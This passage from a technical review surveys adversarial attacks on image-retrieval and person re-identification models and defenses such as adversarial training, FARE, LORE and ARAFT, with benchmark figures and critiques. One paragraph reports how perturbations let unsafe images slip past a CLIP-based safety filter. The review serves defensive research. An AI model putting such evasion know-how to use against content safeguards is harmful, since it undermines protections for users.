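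The training sets also have few images per person. Market-1501 has 12,936 training images, about 17 per person, and DukeMTMC, the other common benchmark, has 16,522 images of 702 people, about 24 per person. The number varies widely, because someone who often walks past the cameras gets many more images than someone who passes once. Many images of the same person are also nearly identical frames from one video. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues (a different group from Mo Zhou's, which developed EST and ACT) found that accuracy varies a lot between people under both ordinary and adversarial training, which they attribute to the uneven data.

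A separate problem is that the system discards the classifier after training, so it loses any of the model's robustness that adversarial training has put there.

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, where the training and test classes are the same and a classifier is still useful at test time. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18, then retrained only the classifier on clean images. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.1%. With a ResNet-50, accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%.

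They conclude that part of the robustness is in the classifier. That seems right, but the part is small, since both networks keep about 94% of their accuracy under attack. The test is also indirect, because it replaces a robust classifier with an ordinary one, whereas a re-identification system ranks images without a classifier.

Most of the results below involve three attacks. The furthest-negative attack (FNA) is the PGD variant described earlier, which moves a query away from images of the same person and towards the most distant other person. The self-metric attack (SMA) is essentially the embedding shift attack. Metric I-FGSM only moves the query away from images of the same person.

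### Training on stored perturbations

Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at a defense in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*. They trained an ordinary model, used it to compute a perturbed copy of every training image, and trained a new model on the clean and perturbed images together to replace the old one. This is called offline adversarial training because the developer computes the perturbations once, on a frozen model, and doesn't update them as the new model learns.

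Adversarial training appeared to make the models much more robust. For a ResNet-50 trained with a classification loss on Market-1501, it raised mAP on a gallery perturbed by up to 5/255 from 0.4% to 74.1%, while clean mAP fell only from 77.5% to 76.7%. A ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss reached 57.5% mAP on its attacked gallery, but its clean mAP fell from 67.9% to 59.9%.

Bai and colleagues appear to have computed the attacked galleries on the undefended networks and then used the same images to test the defended ones. The defended networks had been trained to resist perturbations computed on the undefended ones. An attacker who has a defended network's weights can compute new perturbations, and the defense then does almost nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 comparison, FNA at 8/255 reduces the offline-trained model's mAP on Market-1501 to 0.30%, compared with 0.20% for a model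 with no defense. On DukeMTMC, both have 0.10%.

The later evaluation also has a larger budget and perturbs the query instead of the gallery. But other defenses keep well over 0.30% under the same attack, so models can resist it at least partly.

### Recomputing the attack during training

The obvious fix is to recompute the perturbations on the current model at each step, as Mądry and colleagues did for classifiers. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch did this for re-identification with GOAT, in the 2020 paper that introduced FNA and SMA. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (Gong, Huang and Chen, 2021) describes GOAT as training with a triplet loss on FNA perturbations. The sampling is "guided" because FNA selects which images to push the embedding away from and which to pull it towards.

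Recomputing the attack during training, as standard adversarial training does, makes a clear difference. In the 2025 comparison, this method keeps an mAP of 8.6% on Market-1501 under FNA at 8/255. Clean mAP falls from 78.5% to 69.7%, a much larger drop than with offline training.

GOAT may also generalise less well to new places. Gong and colleagues trained models on one benchmark and tested them on clean images from the other. When trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC, an ordinary model reached 18.9% mAP and GOAT reached 11.4%. In the other direction the difference was small, 19.6% against 18.5%.

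*Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy* (Wei, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed DAS, which varies the attack budget during training. On Market-1501, DAS has an mAP of 12.7% under the same attack, and its clean mAP of 69.8% is practically the same as that of standard adversarial training. On DukeMTMC, it raises mAP from 7.5% to 11.2% under attack and from 57.3% to 59.0% on clean images. DAS improves on standard adversarial training, but a model with an mAP of 12.7% still misplaces most of the correct matches.

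### Colour changes and image resizing

Gong and colleagues tried to avoid adversarial training. They noticed that attacked queries tend to retrieve people in clothes of the wrong colour, and concluded that attacks mainly exploit colour and, to a lesser extent, outlines. Their joint adversarial defense (JAD) therefore has one part that changes the training images and another that processes images at test time.

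During training, the system replaces one or two colour channels of an image with a greyscale or sketch version, turns whole images grey, or alters only a rectangle within the image. Each of these changes affects 5% or 10% of the images. At test time, the system shrinks each image to 110 × 50 pixels, enlarges it to 220 × 100, shrinks it again, and then resizes it to the network's input size of 256 × 128. The repeated resizing blurs out fine pixel noise but leaves a person's outline largely intact.

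The table shows the mAP on Market-1501 under attacks of up to 5/255. These figures include re-ranking, which reorders the search results according to which images are among each other's nearest neighbours. LTA, an attack by the same group, pushes an image away from a partly grey copy of itself.

| Version | Clean | Metric I-FGSM | SMA | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.7 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
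| Channel mixing only | 85.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| All training changes | 85.6 | 28.7 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| Training changes and resizing | 85.0 | 56.8 | 80.3 | 63.9 |

The training changes don't reduce clean accuracy here. In *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021) had already found that turning 5% of the training images grey raised a baseline's clean mAP from 71.6% to 73.5%. Without re-ranking, however, the full defense lowers clean mAP from 72.2% to 70.3% on Market-1501 and from 62.3% to 57.8% on DukeMTMC.

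There are two reasons to be sceptical of the robustness figures. First, the attacks seem weak. Without re-ranking, metric I-FGSM leaves the undefended model with an mAP of 4.3%, whereas Bai's group reported 0.4% with the same budget. Second, resizing contributes more than half of the gain under two of the three attacks, and an attacker can include the resizing steps when computing gradients. Gong and colleagues argue that varying the sizes at random would still protect the system from such an attacker, but they give no figures.

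The 2025 comparison doesn't include JAD, but it includes two other kinds of image processing, reducing the number of brightness levels and smoothing the image. Together they leave an mAP of only 1.3% under FNA at 8/255 on Market-1501. Resizing might do better, but it would need to be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

### Training on virtual people

Another response to limited data is to train on computer-generated people. In *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, Yang, Weng and colleagues (2022) trained their defense, MetaDefense, with a subset of PersonX, a collection of rendered pedestrians. The subset has 39,852 images of 410 figures, seen from viewpoints 10 degrees apart. Zhou and colleagues credit a defense of this kind to Bian and colleagues, but the Bian paper proposes an attack.

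They first learn a universal attack, which adds the same pixel pattern to every image and shifts the colours. This attack stays fixed while the defended model trains, as in the offline method of Bai's group. In each training step, they update a temporary copy of the model on real images, half of which also appear in perturbed form, and then measure the copy's loss on clean and perturbed images of the virtual people. They then update the actual model to reduce the loss on both sets. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on how well its own updates generalise.

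Without virtual data or meta-learning, the defended model had an mAP of 10.2% on attacked Market-1501 queries. Mixing the virtual images into ordinary training raised this to 21.3%, and using them in the meta-learning step raised it to 31.7%. Replacing the virtual dataset with a real one gave only 16.4%. The full method lowered clean mAP from 78.2% to 75.5% on Market-1501 and from 66.7% to 56.2% on DukeMTMC. Yang and colleagues describe the clean performance as similar to that of normal models, which understates the 10-point loss on DukeMTMC.

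They also compared loss functions. On Market-1501, the cross-entropy loss alone gave 15.4% under attack, the triplet loss alone 26.1%, and the two together 31.7%. Training with the triplet loss alone evidently didn't collapse here, perhaps because a fixed attack can't keep adapting to make every triplet hard.

It isn't clear whether Yang and colleagues recomputed the test attacks on the defended model or reused perturbations from the undefended one, so the 31.7% isn't comparable to the white-box figures for the other defenses. The protection also disappears quickly as the perturbation budget grows, and mAP is only 4.3% at 12/255.

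### The debiased dual-invariant defense

The method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025 returns to recomputed FNA perturbations and adds four components.

Before training the re-identification model, the developer trains a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into images) to produce pictures of a chosen person in the training set. The developer then adds synthetic images for people who have few, until each reaches a set number, roughly the average. If too large a share of someone's images comes from one camera, the diffusion model also generates images of that person in the style of the other cameras. These additions are meant to even out the number of images per person and add some variety to the near-identical video frames.

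**Scaled perturbations and softened labels.** For each training image $x$, the attack runs for eight steps with a budget of 5/255 and produces a perturbed image $\hat x$. The method then multiplies the perturbation by 1.5 and mixes the result with the clean image in a random proportion $\omega$ between 0.3 and 0.8. In one line,

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + 1.5\,(1-\omega)\,(\hat x - x).$$

With $\omega = 0.5$, a pixel that the attack raised by 4 brightness levels ends up 3 levels above its original value. Over the range of $\omega$, the final perturbation is 0.3 to 1.05 times the size of the original, so the effective budget runs from 1.5/255 to 5.25/255 and averages about 3.4/255. The component therefore shrinks the perturbation on average, although its full name is "farthest negative extension softening". It mainly varies the strength of the attack from image to image.

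The labels also change. Ordinary training in this set-up gives the correct identity a weight of 90% and spreads the rest over all the others. For the perturbed image with $\omega = 0.5$, the correct identity gets 92%, the identity that FNA pulled the image towards gets about 0.5%, and every other identity gets about 0.01%. This label weakly indicates which person the attack targeted, but it is no softer than the standard one.

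A second small network, the feature discriminator, learns to tell whether an embedding came from a clean or a perturbed image, and the re-identification model learns to produce embeddings that make the two indistinguishable. If this works perfectly, the discriminator does no better than chance, which means that perturbed images as a group occupy the same region of the embedding space as clean ones. An individual perturbed image could still lie far from its own clean version, so the triplet and classification losses have to keep the two close. The loss term that trains the model against the discriminator has a weight of only 0.001 in the total loss.

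**Self-meta learning.** Each batch has 64 images, four each of 16 people. The method splits it three to one, together with the perturbed versions, into a training part and a test part. It takes one trial gradient step on the training part, measures the loss of the resulting temporary model on the test part, and then updates the original model on the sum of the two losses. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\alpha$ for the size of the trial step, the test loss is approximately

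$$L_{\mathrm{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)\big) \approx L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta).$$

The last term lowers the loss when both gradients point in a similar direction. Training therefore favors updates that also help on images outside the training part. This is meant to imitate the step from known to unknown people, but it does so imperfectly because every identity in the test part is still a training identity that the classifier has seen in other batches.

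### Where the improvement comes from

The next table gives the mAP for ResNet-50, with all attacks at 8/255. "Classifier attack" means adversarial training with PGD on the classification loss, and "metric attack" means adversarial training with FNA but none of the four new components. The figures for the undefended model and the earlier defenses come from the DAS paper, while Zhou and colleagues trained the other models themselves.

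| Training | Figures | Market: clean | FNA | SMA | Duke: clean | FNA | SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | DAS paper | 78.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Offline training | DAS paper | 76.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 69.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | DAS paper | 69.7 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 57.3 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| DAS | DAS paper | 69.8 | 12.7 | 32.1 | 59.0 | 11.2 | 26.1 |
| Classifier attack | new runs | 64.2 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 53.6 | 22.3 | 33.4 |
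| Metric attack | new runs | 67.2 | 28.4 | 45.4 | 54.5 | 23.8 | 40.4 |
| Full 2025 method | new runs | 68.5 | 32.0 | 50.1 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 40.7 |

On Market-1501 under FNA, the new method is two and a half times as robust as DAS, but most of that difference is present before any of the new components are added. Standard adversarial training and the metric-attack baseline are nominally the same method, since both train on FNA perturbations, yet the first keeps 8.6% and the second 28.4%. This change of baseline accounts for 19.8 of the 23.4 points between standard adversarial training and the full method, and the four components together add only 3.6.

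The model trained against attacks on its classifier keeps 26.2%, about twice as much as DAS, even though that should be the wrong attack for this task. Something in the newer set-up must make a large difference, but no experiment isolates the effects of the published settings, which include large input images (384 × 128), 120 epochs and a combination of cross-entropy and hard-mined triplet losses. DAS might do much better if retrained in the same way.

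We do know the effect of batch size. With the metric attack alone, the mAP under FNA on Market-1501 falls as batch size grows, from 30.7% with batches of 32 images to 28.4% with 64, 25.5% with 128 and 23.1% with 256. This 7.6-point range is about twice the combined effect of the new components. Smaller batches give more updates in the same number of epochs and contain fewer very hard negatives, and either could be the reason. The full method outperforms its baseline by 2.3 to 3.6 points at every batch size, which is good evidence that the components help a little.

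The two baselines in the new runs also measure the discarded-classifier problem more directly than the CIFAR-10 test does. On Market-1501, attacking distances instead of the classifier during training adds 2.2 points under FNA and 9.1 under SMA, and it raises clean mAP by 3.0 points. On DukeMTMC, the gains are 1.4, 7.0 and 0.9 points. Aiming the training attack at what the system uses at test time therefore improves robustness, but much more under SMA than under FNA.

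Zhou and colleagues also added each component to the metric-attack baseline separately.

| Added component | Market: clean | FNA | SMA | Duke: clean | FNA | SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 28.4 | 45.4 | 54.5 | 23.8 | 40.4 |
| Diffusion-made images | 67.0 | 29.9 | 45.8 | 55.2 | 24.8 | 39.4 |
| Scaled perturbations and softened labels | 68.3 | 31.0 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 40.2 |
| Feature discriminator | 67.8 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 54.6 | 25.4 | 38.7 |
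| Self-meta learning | 68.2 | 29.5 | 46.9 | 54.9 | 25.1 | 38.7 |
| All four | 68.5 | 32.0 | 50.1 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 40.7 |

Every component helps under FNA, the attack used in training. The scaled perturbations help most on Market-1501, with a gain of 2.6 points, even though they are weaker on average than the ones they replace. The four separate gains add up to 7.1 points, about twice the gain from using all four components together, so their effects must partly overlap. Under SMA on DukeMTMC, each component on its own makes the model slightly worse, and all four together add only 0.3 points.

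Differences this small, such as a one-point gain, could easily be due to chance, because the published figures are the best of three runs and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

The synthetic images address the uneven data most directly, but they add only 1.5 points under FNA on Market-1501 and barely change clean mAP. According to Zhou and colleagues, the full method reduces the variation between people, but a lot remains. Its mAP per person on Market-1501 averages 67.6% with a standard deviation of 22.7 points, so someone one standard deviation below average has an mAP of about 45%. Either uneven data explain only part of the variation, or synthetic images are a poor substitute for real ones.

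With the full method, APNet, a re-identification network with attention modules, gets better results than ResNet-50. It keeps 37.4% on Market-1501 under FNA, with a clean mAP of 73.3%. *RobusTReID* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) develops a separate form of adversarial co-training for vision transformers that aims to avoid an obvious drop in performance on clean images.

### The clean cost and unfamiliar cameras

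In the main table, the full method lowers clean mAP by 10.0 points on Market-1501 and 13.5 on DukeMTMC. Rank-1 falls less, from 92.0% to 88.2% on Market-1501 and from 83.8% to 75.8% on DukeMTMC. Most searches on clean images therefore still return the right person first, but more of the other correct matches appear far down the list.

The true loss of clean accuracy is probably larger, because the undefended figures come from the DAS paper, which used an older set-up. Zhou and colleagues trained their own undefended ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, which reaches a clean mAP of 86.1% on Market-1501 and 77.6% on DukeMTMC. With the full defense, these fall to 70.2% and 57.4%, losses of 15.9 and 20.2 points. The extra depth can't explain much of this, since the defended ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ by only about two points.

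On two even harder benchmarks, the defended models lose about half of their clean mAP and still have little left under attack. On CUHK03, a smaller dataset, the full method lowers a ResNet-50's clean mAP from 43.0% to 24.0%, and FNA at 8/255 reduces it further to 6.1%. On MSMT17, which has 4,101 people and 15 cameras, clean mAP falls from 48.1% to 23.4%, and mAP under attack is 10.6%. The new components help clean retrieval more than robustness here. Compared with using the metric attack alone, they add more than 4 points of clean mAP on both datasets, but less than 2 points under FNA.

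Robustness also drops sharply when a model is used on images from new cameras. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on one benchmark and attacked them on the other, again at 8/255 and with full access to the weights. Under FNA on DukeMTMC, the model trained with the full method on Market-1501 has an mAP of 6.2%, compared with 26.0% for the one trained on DukeMTMC itself. On Market-1501, the model trained on DukeMTMC has an mAP of 7.9%, compared with 32.0% for the one trained on Market-1501.

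Part of this drop is unrelated to attacks, since clean retrieval also gets worse on a new dataset. When models trained on Market-1501 are tested on DukeMTMC, the undefended model has a clean mAP of only 15.1%, compared with 19.1% for the defended one. From DukeMTMC to Market-1501, the undefended model does better, with 25.2% compared with 21.9%. But the defended models also keep a smaller share of their clean mAP under attack on a new dataset, about a third instead of nearly half, so their robustness depends partly on the cameras they trained on.

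## Tying attacked embeddings to a fixed reference

A triplet loss has no fixed target, so training can lower it by moving all the embeddings closer together. A reference term instead compares the attacked embedding with a fixed target, usually the embedding that a frozen copy of the pretrained model gives to the clean version of the same image.

Suppose the frozen model places the three images as in the earlier circle example, with the positive 30 degrees to one side of the anchor and the negative 60 degrees to the other. The loss is the squared distance between each attacked embedding and its own reference. If the network maps all three images to a single point, the lowest average loss it can reach is 0.40, at a point about 9 degrees from the anchor. A model that keeps the images apart has a lower loss as long as the attack moves each embedding less than about 37 degrees from its reference.

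Tying attacked embeddings to a fixed reference doesn't rule out collapse. On the unit sphere, a model that maps every image to one well-chosen point has an average loss of at most 2. An attack that moves embeddings by 1.76, the average for the undefended ResNet-18 on CUB, causes a loss of at least 3.1, so early in training a collapsed model could still have the lower loss. But recovering from this collapse is easier than with a triplet loss, because moving a single image towards its own reference lowers the loss at once, whereas a triplet loss requires a whole class to move together.

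### Class-centre codes in hashing

*CgAT* (Wang, Lin and Li, 2022) uses a target that moves only slowly. The method is for hashing, which reduces each embedding to a short code of $K$ bits so that searching a very large gallery is fast. Each bit is −1 or +1, and the distance between two codes is the number of bits that differ.

For each training image, the developer computes a centre code from the codes of its positives (images that share a label with it) and its negatives (all the others). When every pair of images counts as simply similar or dissimilar, the formula is

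$$b^* = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i} b_i^{(p)} - \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{j} b_j^{(n)}\Big),$$

where $N_p$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. A bit of the centre code is +1 if that bit is +1 more often among the positives than among the negatives. Of all possible codes, this one has the lowest average distance to the positives minus the average distance to the negatives.

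The attack then uses seven PGD steps, with a budget of 8/255, to move the image's code as far as possible from its centre code. Training moves the attacked code back towards the centre code and also keeps the ordinary hashing loss.

The developer recomputes the centre codes from the current codes before every update, but each centre code depends on the whole training set, so a change in a few images rarely flips a bit. The formula also counteracts crowding. Suppose a bit is +1 for 60% of an image's positives and 55% of its negatives. The centre code is then +1 at that bit, even though the bit hardly separates the two groups, and it is −1 for an image with the opposite imbalance. Small differences between classes thus become full bits in the targets. If all codes were identical, however, the two averages would cancel out and there would be no target.

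The table shows mAP for 32-bit codes under a 100-step version of CgAT's own attack, again at 8/255. ATRDH is an earlier hashing defense that trains the model to keep attacked images similar to the originals.

| Dataset | No defense: clean | Attacked | ATRDH: clean | Attacked | CgAT: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 84.0 | 17.0 | 76.7 | 28.0 | 77.1 | 37.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.2 | 9.9 | 70.4 | 30.8 | 72.1 | 54.4 |
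| MS-COCO | 60.5 | 8.9 | 48.0 | 22.6 | 54.1 | 34.2 |

CgAT is more robust than ATRDH and also performs better on clean images, by margins that range from slight to clear. The test attack has the same objective as CgAT's training attack, which might favor CgAT, but CgAT also outperforms ATRDH under the six other attacks in the comparison. All six do less damage to CgAT than its own attack does.

### FARE and the original CLIP embedding

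Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, froze the target completely. They fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used pair of networks that embeds images and captions in one shared space, with a method called FARE. Its loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original image encoder and $\phi$ is the copy in training. The attack raises this distance and training lowers it. The loss needs no labels, captions or triplets, so the developer doesn't have to decide which image of a triplet to perturb.

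Unlike the SES penalty described earlier, it also doesn't fall to zero when all embeddings coincide, because its target is frozen.

A low FARE loss also protects clean retrieval. The allowed attacks include $\delta = 0$, so if every attacked embedding stays within $r$ of its reference, the clean embedding does too. If this bound holds for the query and every gallery image, attacking the query leaves its distance to each gallery image within $2r$ of the pretrained model's clean distance. Two gallery images can then swap places only if their pretrained distances to the query differ by less than $4r$. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a related bound for the similarity between images and captions, which CLIP uses to classify.

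Training ran for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps per image and used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. In practice the loss doesn't get close to zero, so the bound gives little information about how many places in the ranking change, which has to be measured with retrieval tests.

### One target per class, or the frozen model's answer to the attack

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed for CLIP in 2023, also has fixed targets, but only one for each class. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with captions such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the most similar. TeCoA freezes the caption embeddings for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trains CLIP so that each attacked image is most similar to the caption for its class.

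These targets discourage collapse for the same reason that fixed labels do. But they don't specify how images of the same class should be placed relative to each other, which matters when searching for a particular building or person. Schlarmann and colleagues add that nothing fixes the embeddings of classes outside ImageNet, so training can distort them badly. They also object that TeCoA ignores the length of an embedding, but this makes no difference to a search that rescales all embeddings to length one.

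*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. The first keeps the trained model's class probabilities for an attacked image close to frozen CLIP's probabilities for the same attacked image. The second keeps these probabilities close to the trained model's own probabilities for the clean image.

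Using the frozen model's output on an attacked image as a target is a little odd. The two models are identical when training starts, so the attack shifts both outputs in the same way, and the term is zero even though both outputs are wrong. The term can preserve CLIP's existing behavior, but it seems unlikely to make the model much more resistant to attacks.

In the ablation, TeCoA fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, averaged 47.0% clean accuracy on 16 datasets and 27.0% under a PGD attack at 1/255. Adding the loss term that uses frozen CLIP raised clean accuracy to 58.3% but accuracy under attack only to 28.4%. Adding the other term as well raised accuracy under attack to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

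When its frozen-CLIP term compared embeddings by Euclidean distance instead of comparing probabilities, PMG-AFT scored 38.3% on clean images and 22.9% under attack, both lower than TeCoA. This doesn't necessarily count against FARE, which also uses Euclidean distance, because FARE's target comes from the clean image. PMG-AFT's target comes from the attacked image, which the frozen model may put almost anywhere.

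The absolute figures are too high, since undefended CLIP keeps 17.4% under this PGD attack but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT still leads TeCoA under AutoAttack, by 17.9% to 10.3%. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA also works better with the recipe of Schlarmann and colleagues, which uses ten attack steps, than with its original recipe, which used two.

A reference protects a model mainly on the kind of image the model was trained with. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested a PMG-AFT model fine-tuned on ImageNet. With a budget of 1/255, it kept 39.4% accuracy on ImageNet but averaged only 19.7% on four other image sets with ImageNet classes. A model adversarially trained on captioned web images scored lower on ImageNet (31.2%) but slightly higher on the other four (20.6%). Of the three older methods, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, FARE seems to preserve clean accuracy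 best when the training data are the same. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on captioned web images with each method. FARE beat TeCoA on nearly every clean classification test and PMG-AFT on most, though the paper's own method did better than FARE.

### LORE and an explicit limit on clean drift

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training when the attack budget is large, especially at 8/255 and 10/255. One would expect trouble at this stage, because the model has not yet learned to resist the attack, which moves its embeddings a long way. Almost any change that reduces this movement then lowers the loss, including changes that spoil the clean embeddings.

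LORE keeps the FARE loss but sets a limit on how far each clean embedding may drift:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, an embedding may move by at most 32% of its original length, so its direction can change by up to about 18 degrees.

To enforce the limit, the developer trains a second, much smaller network alongside the encoder to output a weight for each image. The total loss is the FARE loss plus this weight times the amount by which the image exceeds the limit. After every few encoder updates, the developer updates the small network once, which raises the weight for images over the limit and lowers it for the others. A penalty with the same constant weight for all images gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

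On DINOv2, the vision network behind SuperVLAD and BoQ, LORE helps most when the perturbation budget in training is large. A mid-sized DINOv2 trained at 8/255 has 80.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet with LORE and 69.4% with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, the figures are 48.5% and 44.1%. For CLIP models trained at 4/255, average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets is 50.2% with LORE, 44.7% with FARE and 64.0% for the original model. Under attack at 4/255, the average is 22.5% with LORE and 18.2% with FARE.

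LORE's limit only excludes some solutions, so the best model within it cannot have a lower FARE loss than the best model overall. If LORE is still more robust, FARE's training must be stopping well short of its own best solution. Khodabandeh and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that the limit steers training away from poor local minima. The reported results are all for classification, though, and LORE's effect on image-to-image search is unknown.

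### Landmark search with robust encoders

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested FARE and TeCoA on image search. They fine-tuned several encoders on ImageNet at 4/255 and used them, with no further training, to find photos of the same landmark in the Oxford and Paris benchmarks. Each benchmark has 70 queries and a gallery of 5,000 to 6,300 images. The attack uses 100 steps and a budget of 4/255 to move the query's embedding as far as possible from its clean position. The table gives mAP on the medium-difficulty version of each benchmark. TeCoA cannot train DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, because DINO has no text encoder.

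| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Oxford: clean | Attacked | Paris: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | None | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | TeCoA | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | FARE | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | None | 36.6 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 4.8 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | FARE | 33.0 | 30.6 | 57.5 | 54.0 |

These are very good results for models that were never trained on a ranking loss or on landmark search. FARE keeps most of its mAP under attack on both benchmarks. TeCoA loses less, but it starts from a lower clean mAP and still scores below FARE under attack.

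With FARE's CLIP encoder, clean performance drops by 2.5 points on Oxford, which fits Croce and colleagues' description of the loss as small. But it drops by 10.5 points on Paris, and on the harder version of Paris clean mAP falls from 52.0% to 37.2%. The attack is fairly mild in one respect, since it moves the query in whatever direction is easiest and doesn't use the gallery. An attack on the ranking itself might do more harm.

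They also built a filter for unsafe images, which gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images. The attacker has the encoder's weights but not those 1,500 images, and alters an unsafe image to move its embedding towards those of 16 safe ones. With perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the training budget, the attack lowers detection of unsafe images from 91.6% to 4.2% with the original CLIP encoder and from 92.2% to 75.0% with the FARE encoder.

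A weak attack doesn't seem to explain the robustness. In a related test, the encoder must choose which of two images is more like a third. Raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference to the FARE encoder at 4/255, and a gradient-free attack found no additional failures. Adversarial fine-tuning also improved clean accuracy on this test from 87.2% to 90.6%, so robust embeddings may match human judgments of similarity better than ordinary ones.

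### Adding a ranking loss to the reference

Neither FARE nor LORE accounts for rankings. Kira and colleagues combined FARE's reference term with a loss on the ranking to fine-tune the place-recognition models SuperVLAD and BoQ, whose R@1 under attack at 1/255 is at most 0.2% without a defense. They call the method anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning (ARAFT), where "anchored" refers to the reference term, not the anchor image of a triplet.

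A training batch has 20 places with four photos each, and the first photo of each place serves as the query $x$. Its hardest positive $p^+$ is the photo of the same place whose embedding is farthest away, and its negatives are the five nearest photos of other places. The attack takes five PGD steps to raise the score $s$ given earlier, with a margin of 0.1 and $p^+$ as the only positive, and keeps the version of the query with the highest score, $x'$. The loss has three parts with equal weights:

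$$L = L_{\mathrm{clean}} + L_{\mathrm{rank}}(x') + \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

$L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the pretrained models' original training loss, computed on unperturbed images. The last term is the reference term, where $f_0$ is the frozen pretrained model.

The ranking part needs a version of rank that has a gradient. Kira and colleagues use a soft rank,

$$\tilde r = 1 + \sum_{n} \sigma\Big(\frac{d(x',p^+) - d(x',n)}{\tau}\Big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{rank}} = 4\tau^2\,\mathrm{softplus}\Big(\frac{\tilde r - 1.5}{\tau}\Big),$$

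where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0,\cdot)$, and $\tau$ is 0.05. Each negative adds almost 1 to the soft rank if it is clearly closer to the query than the positive is, and almost 0 if it is clearly farther away. Suppose the positive is at 0.60 and the negatives are at 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The positive's true rank is 2, its soft rank is 2.14, and the loss is 0.13. If the positive moves to 0.40, the soft rank is 1.06 and the loss is practically zero.

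If this loss were used alone, collapsing the embeddings could still reduce it. When all five negatives are clearly closer than the positive, the soft rank is 6 and the loss is 0.90. If all embeddings coincide, each negative adds one half, so the soft rank is 3.5 and the loss is only 0.40. The reference term counters this because a collapsed model's embeddings are far from most of their references. $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ also counters it, but plain adversarial training includes that term too.

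The training budget rises gradually because pretrained models lose clean accuracy when trained at the full budget from the start. The neighbour-overlap check stops training only when images keep, on average, fewer than 1.5 of their ten original nearest neighbours, so it would catch a collapse but allows a great deal of rearrangement before that.

### Choosing a checkpoint under a limit on clean loss

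Clean accuracy and robustness change throughout training, so a comparison of two methods depends on when each one stops. Kira and colleagues fixed a rule for choosing a checkpoint before their experiments. Every three epochs, they measured the model on 2,000 validation queries from MSLS, a collection of street photos from many cities. The robust score is the average of R@1 under ten-step attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. They chose the checkpoint with the highest robust score among those that had lost no more than five points of clean R@1. If no trained checkpoint qualified, they used the pretrained model.

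ARAFT reached a robust score of 47.3 on SuperVLAD, with a clean loss of 4.6 points, and 55.3 on BoQ, with a clean loss of 4.7 points. Plain adversarial training used the same attack, hardest positives and schedule, but with a hinge loss on the ranking and no reference term. It produced no admissible checkpoint on either model. By the end of the third epoch, it had lost 9.5 points on SuperVLAD, while ARAFT had lost 2.2.

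Raising the limit to a ten-point loss of clean accuracy would not have changed the order. Plain training reached 21.7 on SuperVLAD and 28.7 on BoQ within that limit. It overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points, and it peaked at 56.1 and 58.3. A developer who can accept losses that large would get a more robust model from plain training.

The next table shows R@1 on the test sets. It uses the most robust checkpoints for both ARAFT and plain training. For ARAFT, these are also the checkpoints chosen under the five-point limit. The test attack takes 100 steps and adapts its step size.

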